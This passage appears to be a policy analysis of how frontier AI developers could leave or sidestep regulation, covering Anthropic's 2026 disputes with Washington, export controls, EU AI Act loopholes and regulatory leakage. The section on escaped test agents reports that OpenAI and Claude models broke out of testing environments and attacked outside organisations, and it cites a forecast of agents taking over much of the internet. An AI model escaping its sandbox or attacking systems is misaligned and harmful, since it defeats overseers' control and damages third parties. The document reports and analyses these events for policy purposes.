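Contracts also tie Anthropic to its present sites. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that the company spent $482m on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but had signed $321.4bn of leases that had yet to start. Some of its power contracts last 20 years, about four times as long as its chip leases. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that its purchase and lease obligations total $900.9bn, mostly for computing.

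At least $276.2bn of Anthropic's commitments are to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and it owes that money whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). This is more than twice the $131bn it has on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The money falls due only as the suppliers deliver, so if the government stopped them from serving a departing company, Anthropic and the suppliers might end up in court over who owed what.

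Raising money abroad would be harder too. Toma reports that private investment in AI is nearly ten times greater in the United States than in the EU. Anthropic has applied to list on Nasdaq, and Leicht argues that moving would mean persuading investors again, on an exchange with less capital. Foreign investors such as GIC can already invest in Anthropic as an American company, so it doesn't need to move to reach them.

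Model weights are the easiest asset to move. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. But a developer needs a lot of compute to serve the model to customers and train its successor.

Even if no government resisted, moving would cost more than complying with most rules. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8bn, by Mowshowitz's account. If a move cost it half a year's sales at that rate, it would lose about $34bn. Only a rule that was extraordinarily expensive, or that threatened the company's survival, would justify that loss.

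### How Washington could block a departure

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the US government could stop a frontier developer from leaving, and probably would. A developer that moved its headquarters but kept renting American data centres would still depend on companies that have to obey the US government. To become independent, it would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property.

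The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, cover advanced AI chips. They apply when a controlled item leaves the United States, even if nobody sells it, so a developer would need a licence to ship its own chips to its own building abroad. The president can tighten these controls without asking Congress.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers money. If the president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the act allows the government to freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. A developer whose chips were already overseas would still have to deal with foreign landlords, banks and suppliers, and the government could block those transactions. Breaking either set of rules can lead to prison.

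The developer's suppliers would also have to comply. American cloud companies, shippers and banks would face penalties for helping it, and nearly every large foreign bank needs access to the United States. The developer could not move its chips secretly, because it would need to move millions, and smugglers often move only a few thousand at a time. If it abandoned its American assets and started again, it would probably lose its place at the frontier. Redwood Research concludes that developers cannot credibly threaten to leave.

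### Anthropic's disputes with the government in 2026

Anthropic has not tried to leave, but its disputes with the government show how some of these powers work. In February the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. The company refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* says Anthropic was the first American company to receive that label. In March the Pentagon ordered its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

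The courts have given Anthropic only partial protection. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge found that the designation was unlawful and violated the company's constitutional rights. But on 25 September an appeals court upheld a separate designation that the Pentagon had made under another statute (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

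The Commerce Department went further on 12 June. It ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if that person was in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Officials worried about a technique for bypassing the safeguards that stop people from using Fable for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had revealed only minor flaws, which other companies' models could also find. On 26 June Commerce allowed some trusted organisations to use Mythos. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce lifted the controls four days later and that Fable returned worldwide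 on 1 July.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department had often used such letters for chip equipment bound for China, but never so broadly. The episode shows how quickly the government can act, since Anthropic withdrew its best models within hours of receiving an order it thought mistaken.

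The order also made other governments more interested in hosting the company. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it showed the danger of relying on a few American providers (Fortune's *Canadian PM warns US restrictions on Anthropic show danger* (2026)). Austria wrote to the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, proposing that the EU consider hosting Anthropic, according to The News International's *Austria lobbies EU to host Anthropic; Seeking AI sovereignty* (2026).

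Leicht had warned in March against such public offers, arguing that officials in Washington knew Anthropic could not realistically leave, so an offer would give it no leverage and might provoke more retaliation. The company's later behaviour fits that view. It filed for an American stock-market listing in October and kept adding to its computing commitments. It also opened an office in Singapore that month, but gave no investment figure or headcount (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*).

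### Testing the argument

Anthropic rents most of its computing capacity, so the chips would be even harder to move than Redwood Research's account of export licences suggests. Amazon and Google would have to agree to ship their own equipment abroad for a customer in a dispute with their government. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres. It would need licences to take any advanced chips it owned out of the country.

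Redwood Research is less convincing when it says that taking intellectual property abroad would be illegal. The Biden administration put the weights of some advanced models on the export control list, but the Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025. The Commerce Department could impose a new control by letter, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers weights the clearest target. Until the department sent such a letter, a developer might lawfully be able to send its weights to an allied country, and the government could not then recall the copy.

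A developer might also move abroad and keep using American data centres over the internet. Leicht thinks Washington could easily stop this, but its legal power to do so is uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to give Commerce that power, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked it.

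Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a similar point about the June order. A person who sends a prompt to Fable receives an answer but not the model's weights or source code, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic has exported the model. A customer with staff in Canada sued over the order on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

The emergency powers have limits too. The president must identify a threat from abroad, which would be harder if the developer were moving to Canada, though courts usually defer to such declarations. The act also exempts "informational materials". In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that exemption to block restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. A developer could argue that the exemption covers model weights too.

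In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act does not authorise tariffs. Redwood Research replies that tariffs are taxes, whereas its argument concerns outright prohibitions. The distinction is fair, because the act is ordinarily used to freeze assets and block payments. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so the government might use the same approach against a developer that had moved abroad.

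A developer with a good legal case could still wait too long for a ruling. Anthropic waited almost six months for the August ruling against the Pentagon. Losing most of its compute for six months would harm a frontier developer far more than losing one government customer harmed Anthropic. The government may therefore be able to deter a departure with an order that a court would eventually overturn.

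Suppliers would probably comply, as large European companies did when the United States restored sanctions on Iran. According to Rozenshtein, the partner that alerted the government to the problem with Fable in June was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its main compute suppliers.

Political will is harder to judge. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes repeated changes of policy, and the same administration has allowed more chip exports, including to China. Redwood Research argues that a departing developer would face stricter treatment than chip exports, because the exports earn money for American companies, make other countries more reliant on American technology, and can be stopped later, whereas the government could hardly force a developer to return. These reasons are persuasive for a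 sudden and public departure. The Pentagon also kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a risk, which suggests that officials wanted access to its models and would be reluctant to lose it.

These arguments are less persuasive for a gradual move. Redwood Research expects a backlash against that too, but there might be no single event to provoke one. American companies that inverted had often spent years moving their patents abroad first. If a developer replaced a fifth of its chips each year and put half of the new ones overseas, it would have 20% of its compute abroad after two years and half after five, without announcing that it was leaving. The Biden administration's rule, which is no longer in place, would have required some companies to keep at least half of their compute in the United States.

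### Data centres abroad and in orbit

Some of the largest overseas projects are in the Gulf. OpenAI and several partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, as part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. That November the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia.

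These campuses show that a developer can build abroad with the US government's approval. They are much weaker evidence that it could use them to escape US control, because the chips come with US export conditions and the developer would need further licences to replace them or add more.

Leicht nevertheless favours a gradual expansion, until allied democracies host a sizeable minority of American developers' compute and business. This would make it harder for one government to shut a developer down. But Leicht also wants host countries to gain leverage from being able to switch off a data centre if the developer broke its promises. A developer with data centres in five countries would have more governments to satisfy.

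Some countries offer foreign data centres a special legal status. Estonia keeps copies of important government records in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, which has agreed not to enter or search it. In 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would extend this status to commercial data centres and let a foreign country's law govern the data inside. An American developer that chose American law would escape Saudi rules but not US federal ones. To escape both, it would need a third country to agree to let its law govern the data, and the conditions on the developer's chips would still apply.

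Companies are also exploring data centres in orbit, where sunlight is plentiful and no local government controls the site. Google plans to launch two test satellites in early 2027. But under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, much as a ship is subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies.

Owners have less choice about where to register a satellite than a ship, because only a country involved in the launch can register the satellite. The United States is one of those countries if the rocket takes off from Florida. American export rules do not treat a launch into space as an export, which is a small gap in Redwood Research's argument. But the launch needs a federal licence, and nobody has yet shown that orbital computing could support a frontier developer.

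### Starting again in another country

Founders and researchers can leave without taking the company with them. Former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023, and Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later based a new company there. Redwood Research accepts that individuals can leave, but doubts that they would remember enough to compete with their former companies. They would also need capital and chips, and the United States could restrict chip sales if it saw the new company as a way around its rules.

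This route is slow, but export controls might encourage more people to take it. Rozenshtein warns that controls on weights could stop foreign researchers at American developers from using the models they work on, and make it harder to recruit others. In June, Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to Mythos for two weeks, until the Commerce Department exempted them.

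## How AI developers avoid rules without leaving

A frontier AI developer can avoid some rules without moving its headquarters or its chips. It can keep one product out of a market, do one stage of its work in another country, or structure an activity so that it falls into a less strictly regulated legal category. Each costs far less than moving the company.

### Releasing products late or not at all

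*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper by the AI policy research centre GovAI, covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares their availability in the EU and Britain with that in the United States. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in Britain.

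Few of these delays kept Europeans from the best model of the day. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on a broad index of capabilities. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, although European software developers could build on the model from the start.

GovAI lists 68 cases of delay or non-release, apparently counting the EU and Britain separately. It attributes 56 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of compute or missing language support. Data protection law was the main barrier, especially where it restricts training on personal data. Products that handled images, sound or live video had more trouble than text-only products. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delays, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the study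 period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

Companies themselves blame the AI Act more readily. Euronews (2026) lists it among the reasons they most often give for late launches in the EU, along with data protection and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. GovAI had to judge causes from public sources and calls its attributions tentative. Companies have a reason to blame delays on rules they are lobbying against, and to keep quiet when a product is not ready. The count of late releases is therefore more reliable than the share that GovAI attributes to regulation.

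The EU and Britain have broadly similar data protection laws, but GovAI thinks regulation caused more trouble in the EU because regulators there enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. Legal uncertainty alone can make it worth delaying a launch. Suppose a new feature would earn €1m a month in the EU, and launching it before regulators have clarified the law carries a 5% risk of a €200m fine. The expected penalty is €10m, while waiting six months for guidance that removes the risk costs €6m. The company should wait, even if the guidance turns out to require no change to the product.

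That would help explain why delays became less common, though GovAI also suggests that developers had become more commercial and better at compliance. It found no delayed public releases in the EU or Britain in the first five months of 2026, although developers restricted a few models, such as Claude Mythos, to selected organisations. GovAI suggests that, after the American order that made Anthropic switch off its newest models, US national security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

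A company that withholds a product gives up the business instead of doing it under a lighter rule, so withholding is not arbitrage in the strict sense. Training a model abroad and then selling it at home is much closer to arbitrage.

### Training in another country

Copyright law generally depends on where the copying takes place. Training a model involves copying huge numbers of texts or images, and a developer that rents its computing power can choose the country where this happens. The photo agency Getty Images ran into this problem when it sued Stability AI, a London-based developer, alleging that it had trained Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model, on Getty's photographs without permission.

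During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training of Stability's model because it could not show that the training took place in Britain, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Getty Images v Stability AI*. It also dropped a claim about the images the model produced, after Stability blocked the relevant prompts.

Getty's remaining copyright claim relied on a rule about imports. In British law, a copy made abroad can count as infringing if making it in Britain would have broken copyright. A company that knowingly imports or deals in such copies is liable. Getty argued that the model's weights were an infringing copy of this kind (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). If the argument had succeeded, training abroad would not have protected a developer that brought its model into Britain.

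The High Court rejected the argument in November 2025. It found that the weights were not infringing copies, according to Faegre Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But the judge added that if they had been, offering the model for download in Britain would have infringed copyright, according to LexBlog. Stability's win on this part of the case therefore did not depend on where it made the weights.

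Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty has taken the case to the Court of Appeal. If Getty wins, whether UK copyright law applies would in effect depend on where a model is distributed rather than where it is trained. The case does not show that Stability trained its model abroad to escape British law, since developers also choose data centres for their price and capacity.

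The AI Act requires anyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and a recital extends this duty to models trained elsewhere. But Yew and colleagues point out that nobody has settled whether EU copyright law applies to training outside the EU. If it does not, a developer that trains in Virginia may have to do little to follow such a policy. The EU's code of practice sets firmer commitments, but only for developers that sign it.

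In its first reported requests to developers under the Act, the Commission asked about compliance on copyright as well as safety and cybersecurity, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Act also requires public summaries of training data, but these have so far been of limited help to copyright owners. AIAL, a research group in Dublin, found in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that none of the summaries it assessed mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training.

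Developers cannot escape legal claims over a model's answers by training it elsewhere, because the answers reach users in the country whose law applies. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested Google could be liable if its Gemini model gives answers that infringe copyright. The court does not have to follow the adviser, but if it does, developers will have a strong reason to stop their models from reproducing news articles, wherever the models were trained.

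### Renting chips in a third country

Chinese developers have moved training abroad for a different reason, which is to use advanced chips that are hard for them to buy. American export controls restrict sales of these chips to China, and to companies with headquarters there even if they want the chips for use elsewhere. But a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent remote access to a Chinese one, because the controls depended on who bought a chip and where it went, and American officials had long advised that using a computer remotely was not an export.

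The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data, and had used rented servers with Nvidia chips there. That November, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were training models in data centres in South-East Asia. These reports show that renting chips abroad works, but not how much it weakens American export controls. Renting also makes the Chinese company dependent on a foreign data-centre operator, whose supply of chips the American government could restrict.

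In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule to limit the number of chips available in third countries. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes the rule's three tiers. Close allies could import as many chips as they liked, most other countries were limited to 50,000 advanced chips unless the buyers met demanding security requirements, and China and other adversaries could import practically none. The rule would have restricted honest customers in Malaysia as well as companies that rent chips to Chinese developers, and the Trump administration dropped it that May. The House of Representatives' bill on remote access is more direct because it would let the Commerce Department control who uses the chips.

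### Manus's move to Singapore

Manus, a start-up founded in China, makes an AI agent that carries out tasks using other companies' models. Manus and its parent company, Butterfly Effect, moved their headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025. The Executive Brief's *Singapore courts OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic*, which draws on a Fortune article, says they moved to avoid Western regulatory scrutiny and raise money more easily around the world. That December, Manus sold itself to Meta for $2bn. The Chinese government quickly moved to block the sale, and in April 2026 it ordered the companies to undo it.

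The article offers two explanations for why the Singapore company gave no protection. One is that Manus still had operations in China, which gave Beijing jurisdiction. The other is that regulators had looked past the Singapore company to the Chinese origin of its technology, as Sebastian Wiendieck, a lawyer who runs a firm's China practice, told the broadcaster CNA.

These explanations have different consequences for other start-ups. If Beijing's authority came from the remaining operations, a company could escape by closing its Chinese offices and moving all its staff, though this would cost much more than a new registration. If it came from the technology's origin, no later move would be enough, because a company cannot change where it developed its first product. Wiendieck expects any AI start-up founded in China to face intense scrutiny if it tries to sell itself to an American buyer.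 If so, founders who want that option would have to start the company outside China.

### Finding a lighter category in the AI Act

A developer may also avoid duties without relocating, by changing how the law classifies its work. Yew and colleagues describe ways firms might do this under the AI Act through "avoision", which means following the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. They sort these methods into three tiers and give a precedent for each from another field.

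| Tier | What a firm would argue | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The Act does not cover its product at all | Seed producers altered crops with radiation and chemicals, which EU rules on genetic modification did not cover |
| Exemptions | Its work counts as scientific research or open-source software | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for research |
| Categories | Its product belongs in a lower-risk class, or another company bears the main duties | Chrysler designed a car to count as a light truck under American environmental rules |

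The precedents show that firms respond to legal categories in this way, but the AI cases are mostly hypotheses. Yew and colleagues published them in June 2025, before most of the Act applied, and accept that courts may reject some of the arguments. For example, a firm might route its AI system's advice through an employee outside the EU, then argue that only the employee's decision reached Europe. A court could well decide that Europeans were still using the system's output, which would bring the system under the Act.

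For frontier developers, the most important category is models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this category if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Yew and colleagues suggest that developers might keep a capable model just below that threshold. Caputo points out that the threshold could also miss capable models even when developers aren't trying to avoid it, because some newer methods improve a model by using more computation when it answers a question, rather than during training.

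Staying below the threshold helps the largest developers less than smaller ones. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was already in the category. The Commission can also put a model there because of its capabilities, so a firm that stays below the threshold avoids the presumption but is not exempt. Smaller developers gain more because the Commission may not be watching them.

Yew and colleagues suggest that legislators could state that a system is still covered even if a person or ordinary software handles its output last. They also propose technical standards to define what a developer must publish for a model to count as open-source, how to add up the computing used in training, and which capability tests to use. Finally, they suggest that independent assessors should judge risk. Independent assessment would probably help most, since better definitions are of limited use if developers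 still classify their own products.

### Models used only inside the company

The AI Act does not apply to models built and used solely for scientific research and development, or to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. These exemptions are meant to protect research, but they could also cover some of the most capable models while their developers are still using them privately.

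OpenAI's staff had access to GPT-4 for six months before its release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines whether the EU's AI Act covers such internal use. A particular concern is that a developer may use its best model to help build a more capable one, with less and less human involvement. California's Senate Bill 53 explicitly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Act has no equally clear provision.

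Pistillo nevertheless finds a good argument that the Act applies. The Act covers companies that put an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system for their own use in the EU. The Commission's guidelines also list using a model in internal processes as an example of placing it on the market. On this reading, the Act covers in-house use unless the developer built and used the model only for research. A model also used to review legal documents or help the human resources department would presumably not qualify for this exception. Only the work done before in-house use began would still be exempt.

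That reading covers a company's own use only if it is "in the Union", and it is unclear how courts will interpret the phrase. The Act may apply if an American developer gives a model to its staff in Dublin, but it may not if only staff in San Francisco have access. Shutting out a European office costs far less than shutting out European customers. Threatening to block sales in the EU also gives regulators little leverage over a developer that does not plan to sell the model.

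If the developer later sells the model in Europe, EU rules apply. They require providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks throughout a model's life, including during development. The gap is therefore widest for a model that the developer never intends to sell.

### The escaped test agents

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 may show how broad these exemptions are. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. These incidents prompted the Commission's requests for information and the formal investigations it is preparing.

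Constantin reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered outside evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether developers test models in environments the models cannot escape. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the central legal question as whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

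Lawyers who doubt it rely on the exemption for research and testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, according to Stanciuc. The exemption for testing before release does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but that phrase seems to describe planned trials, and these agents got out unplanned. The Commission has a better argument under the duty to manage risk throughout a model's life, at least for any model the company later sold in Europe.

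The Commission has also asked whether the attacks hit any organisations based in the EU. If they did, its case would be more closely tied to Europe, because the harm would have occurred there even if the tests did not. In early December a spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

Neither company is known to have arranged its tests to avoid the Act, so the incidents are not evidence of avoision. But if the exemption covers tests that end in attacks on outsiders, developers will have more incentive for avoision, because they could keep their most dangerous experiments outside the Act without moving any servers.

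### Licensing the technology and hiring the staff

AI companies have already structured deals to avoid merger review. In the United States, companies must notify the antitrust agencies before a large purchase of shares or assets and wait while the agencies examine it. In December 2025 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, agreed to pay $20bn to license technology from Groq, which designs chips for running AI models. Groq's chief executive, president and core engineering team took jobs at Nvidia. Groq remained an independent company with a cloud service, and it can still license its technology to others.

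HSF Kramer, a law firm, gives two reasons the companies did not have to notify anyone. The Federal Trade Commission has long held that a licence, whatever its price, is not an asset for this purpose if the seller can grant the same rights to others. Hiring people does not require notification either. The agencies can still challenge the deal, but by then the engineers have moved, and undoing the deal is much harder than blocking it beforehand.

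Under an anti-avoidance rule, the agencies must disregard any arrangement that companies use to avoid notification and look at the deal's substance. In March 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal suggested that Nvidia might have broken this rule. They argued that a licence from Groq would be less valuable to other companies now that Groq's key engineers worked for Nvidia. A month earlier, they and Senator Ron Wyden had listed five similar deals by large technology companies.

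HSF Kramer thinks the rule does not normally apply to such deals. In past cases, companies had bought shares through a hidden agent or paid in full before asking for clearance. For example, Canon paid $6.1bn for Toshiba's medical business in 2016, using options and a temporary holding company to put off taking formal control until the agencies cleared the purchase. Nvidia's deal with Groq had no later step in which Nvidia would take formal control, and the licence gave Nvidia something of real value.

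This is a fair reading of the old cases, but the Federal Trade Commission's staff proposed a broader test after the Canon case. Under it, a deal would fail if the companies chose its structure for the benefit of avoiding or delaying notification. If Nvidia chose a licence to get Groq's engineers without months of review, the deal would fail. If it wanted the engineers and designs but had no use for the cloud service, the deal might pass. Canon and Toshiba paid $2.5m each in penalties, together less than 0.1% of the deal's price, so a similar fine would hardly deter a company.

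In a similar arrangement in 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and licensed its models. Britain's competition authority looked at what Microsoft had gained and decided that the team and its know-how amounted to a business. It therefore reviewed the deal as a merger, and then cleared it.

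## When only some governments constrain AI

Even a developer that obeys every rule it faces has competitors in countries without those rules. A rule's worldwide effect therefore depends partly on how other governments and developers respond.

### A game between governments and firms

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game in three steps. A government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then either comply, usually by adapting their products to local rules, or evade the rules. If some evade, the government either tolerates it or extends its reach, for instance by applying its law to foreign conduct that causes harm at home. Companies' last option is to leave the market.

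A developer and a government each act on what they expect the other to do next. Suppose complying costs a developer $40m, while evading costs $10m if the government tolerates it and $100m if the government extends its rules to cover the developer anyway. Evading has the lower expected cost if the developer puts the chance of such an extension below one-third. A government that developers expect to extend its rules may therefore seldom need to, because more of them will comply.

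When many governments play at once, Lancieri and colleagues see four possible results.

| Result | What governments do | What developers do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Set their own rules and tolerate some evasion | Sell across borders with modest changes | Stricter consumer protection in the EU than in the United States |
| Harmonisation | Agree on common rules or recognise each other's | Follow similar rules everywhere | Merger review |
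| Unilateral imposition (the Brussels effect) | One large market sets a strict rule | Adopt it worldwide | Apple's switch to USB-C chargers |
| Global fragmentation | Insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Build separate products or abandon markets | China's controls on training data and foreign AI |

In *AI regulation* (2025), the article behind the model, Lancieri and colleagues expect partial fragmentation, in which governments insist on their own rules for things like compute and training data but cooperate where the benefits are clear. They suggest that countries with similar interests may form clubs with common rules. They also warn that governments could adopt the same weak rules because companies have lobbied all of them for the same thing. These predictions are judgements rather than estimates from data, though the American order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best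 models in June 2026 fits the prediction of partial fragmentation.

### Leakage without anyone moving

A rule can shift business to developers it does not cover, even if every developer it does cover stays where it is and complies. If the rule delays the covered developers' models or makes them more expensive, customers in other countries can buy from an uncovered rival, and investors can fund that rival.

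Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, cross borders even more easily. A company in a strict country can run a foreign model on its own computers without buying anything from the developer. The government can regulate how the company uses the model, but it has little power over a foreign developer with no local sales or property, and nobody can recall copies that have already been downloaded.

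Suppose a rule makes the developers it covers cut frontier training by 20 units, and rivals elsewhere add 6. Leakage is 6 ÷ 20, or 30%, and the world total falls by 14.

Leakage could also be negative, because developers learn from one another. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic competes with these companies, and the number of exchanges does not show how much their models improved. But if followers depend on answers from the leader's model, a rule that slows the leader will slow them too. If rivals in the example cut their training by 2 units instead of adding 6, leakage would be −10% and the world total would fall by 22 units.

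### When a small leak matters

For harms that grow with total activity, 30% leakage is tolerable. If each unit of training does the same damage, for example through the electricity it uses, the rule still achieves 70% of what it would have achieved without leakage.

Leakage may be far worse if a single developer can cause the harm. Suppose a developer needs 10 units of training to build a model that can escape and attack computers worldwide, and the largest rival outside the rule has 5. If that rival adds all 6 of the extra units, it can build the model, even though the world is doing less training than before. If six small rivals add one unit each instead, leakage is still 30%, but none of them can build it.

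In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discusses the OpenAI agents that escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one person's forecast, but the damage would not depend on how careful other developers had been.

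Partial coverage can still help against such harms. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance a year of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 9.6%. If a rule cuts the risk from four of them to 0.5% each, the total falls to 3.9%. The fifth developer's risk would have to rise about fourfold, to nearly 8%, to cancel the gain. That could happen if it took over the others' customers and investors and hurried to exploit its lead. It is less likely if the fifth developer lacks the chips to expand.

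### The argument that restraint is futile or dangerous

Opponents of regulation often argue that if one country restrains its developers, others will build the same systems anyway and gain an advantage. Abiri (2025) collects examples in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. In a March 2025 submission that also asked for relief from state AI laws, OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google described a global competition in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry".

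Abiri calls the policy that follows from this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it rests on three false assumptions: that a country can keep the lead it gains by deregulating, that regulation slows innovation, and that a faster but less regulated industry makes the country safer.

Abiri counters the first by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Those figures come from a public ranking based on users' votes and end in early 2025. The best open-weight models now come from China and are some months behind the best American models. Public comparisons may understate the American lead because they leave out models that developers keep to themselves or share with only a few customers.

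A short lead suggests that a country gains little by giving up safeguards for a few months' advantage, but also that a few months' delay could lose the lead. Whether that matters depends on how quickly a lead compounds. Amodei says progress has become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. If so, a lead of a few months may matter more now than when Abiri's figures were collected.

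On the second assumption, Abiri cites research on environmental rules, which generally finds that they have small effects on competitiveness and prompt some innovation. Studies of factories and carbon permits have similar findings. But these rules slow firms down only as a side effect, if at all, so we can infer little from this evidence about a rule meant to slow AI development.

Abiri's reply to the third assumption is the most persuasive. If an American model helps someone make a biological weapon, that weapon can kill Americans whether or not China has a better model. Removing safeguards such as model testing and DNA order screening therefore weakens a country's own security, and winning the race does not restore it. This justifies many safeguards even if no other country adopts them.

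Abiri's conclusion that "the only way to win this game is not to play" holds for measures such as testing, since a country benefits from testing its own models whatever others do. It does not justify every kind of restraint. A country may benefit from slowing down only if its rivals do too, and it may lose to them if it slows down alone.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts part of the argument about rivals. He considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he still wants to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises the reply to the worry about China as follows: the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Amodei supports three bills on chips for this purpose. If chip controls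 limited rivals in the earlier example to adding 2 units, leakage would fall from 30% to 10%.

### Making access to chips conditional

Export controls keep chips from particular countries. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes using them to reward countries that regulate frontier AI. The proposal is based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material to countries that lack approved safeguards. An international AI agency would check whether each country properly regulated frontier training. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that passed.

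Belfield wants to prevent "compute havens", countries that would attract developers by leaving them unregulated, as tax havens attract profits. A haven could not rely for long on chips it already had. If the compute needed to stay at the frontier tripled every year, a country that had exactly enough today and added none would have a third of what it needed after one year and a ninth after two.

The supply chain also makes the plan more practical than it sounds. Many steps in the chain depend on one to three companies, concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield would begin with a register of chips, which could require reports from as few as six companies, and then add audits and security features built into the chips. For example, an inspector could send a chip a coded message and time the reply, which would arrive slightly later than expected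 if the chip had been smuggled from Europe to China. Members would withhold chips from countries outside the scheme only in the final stage.

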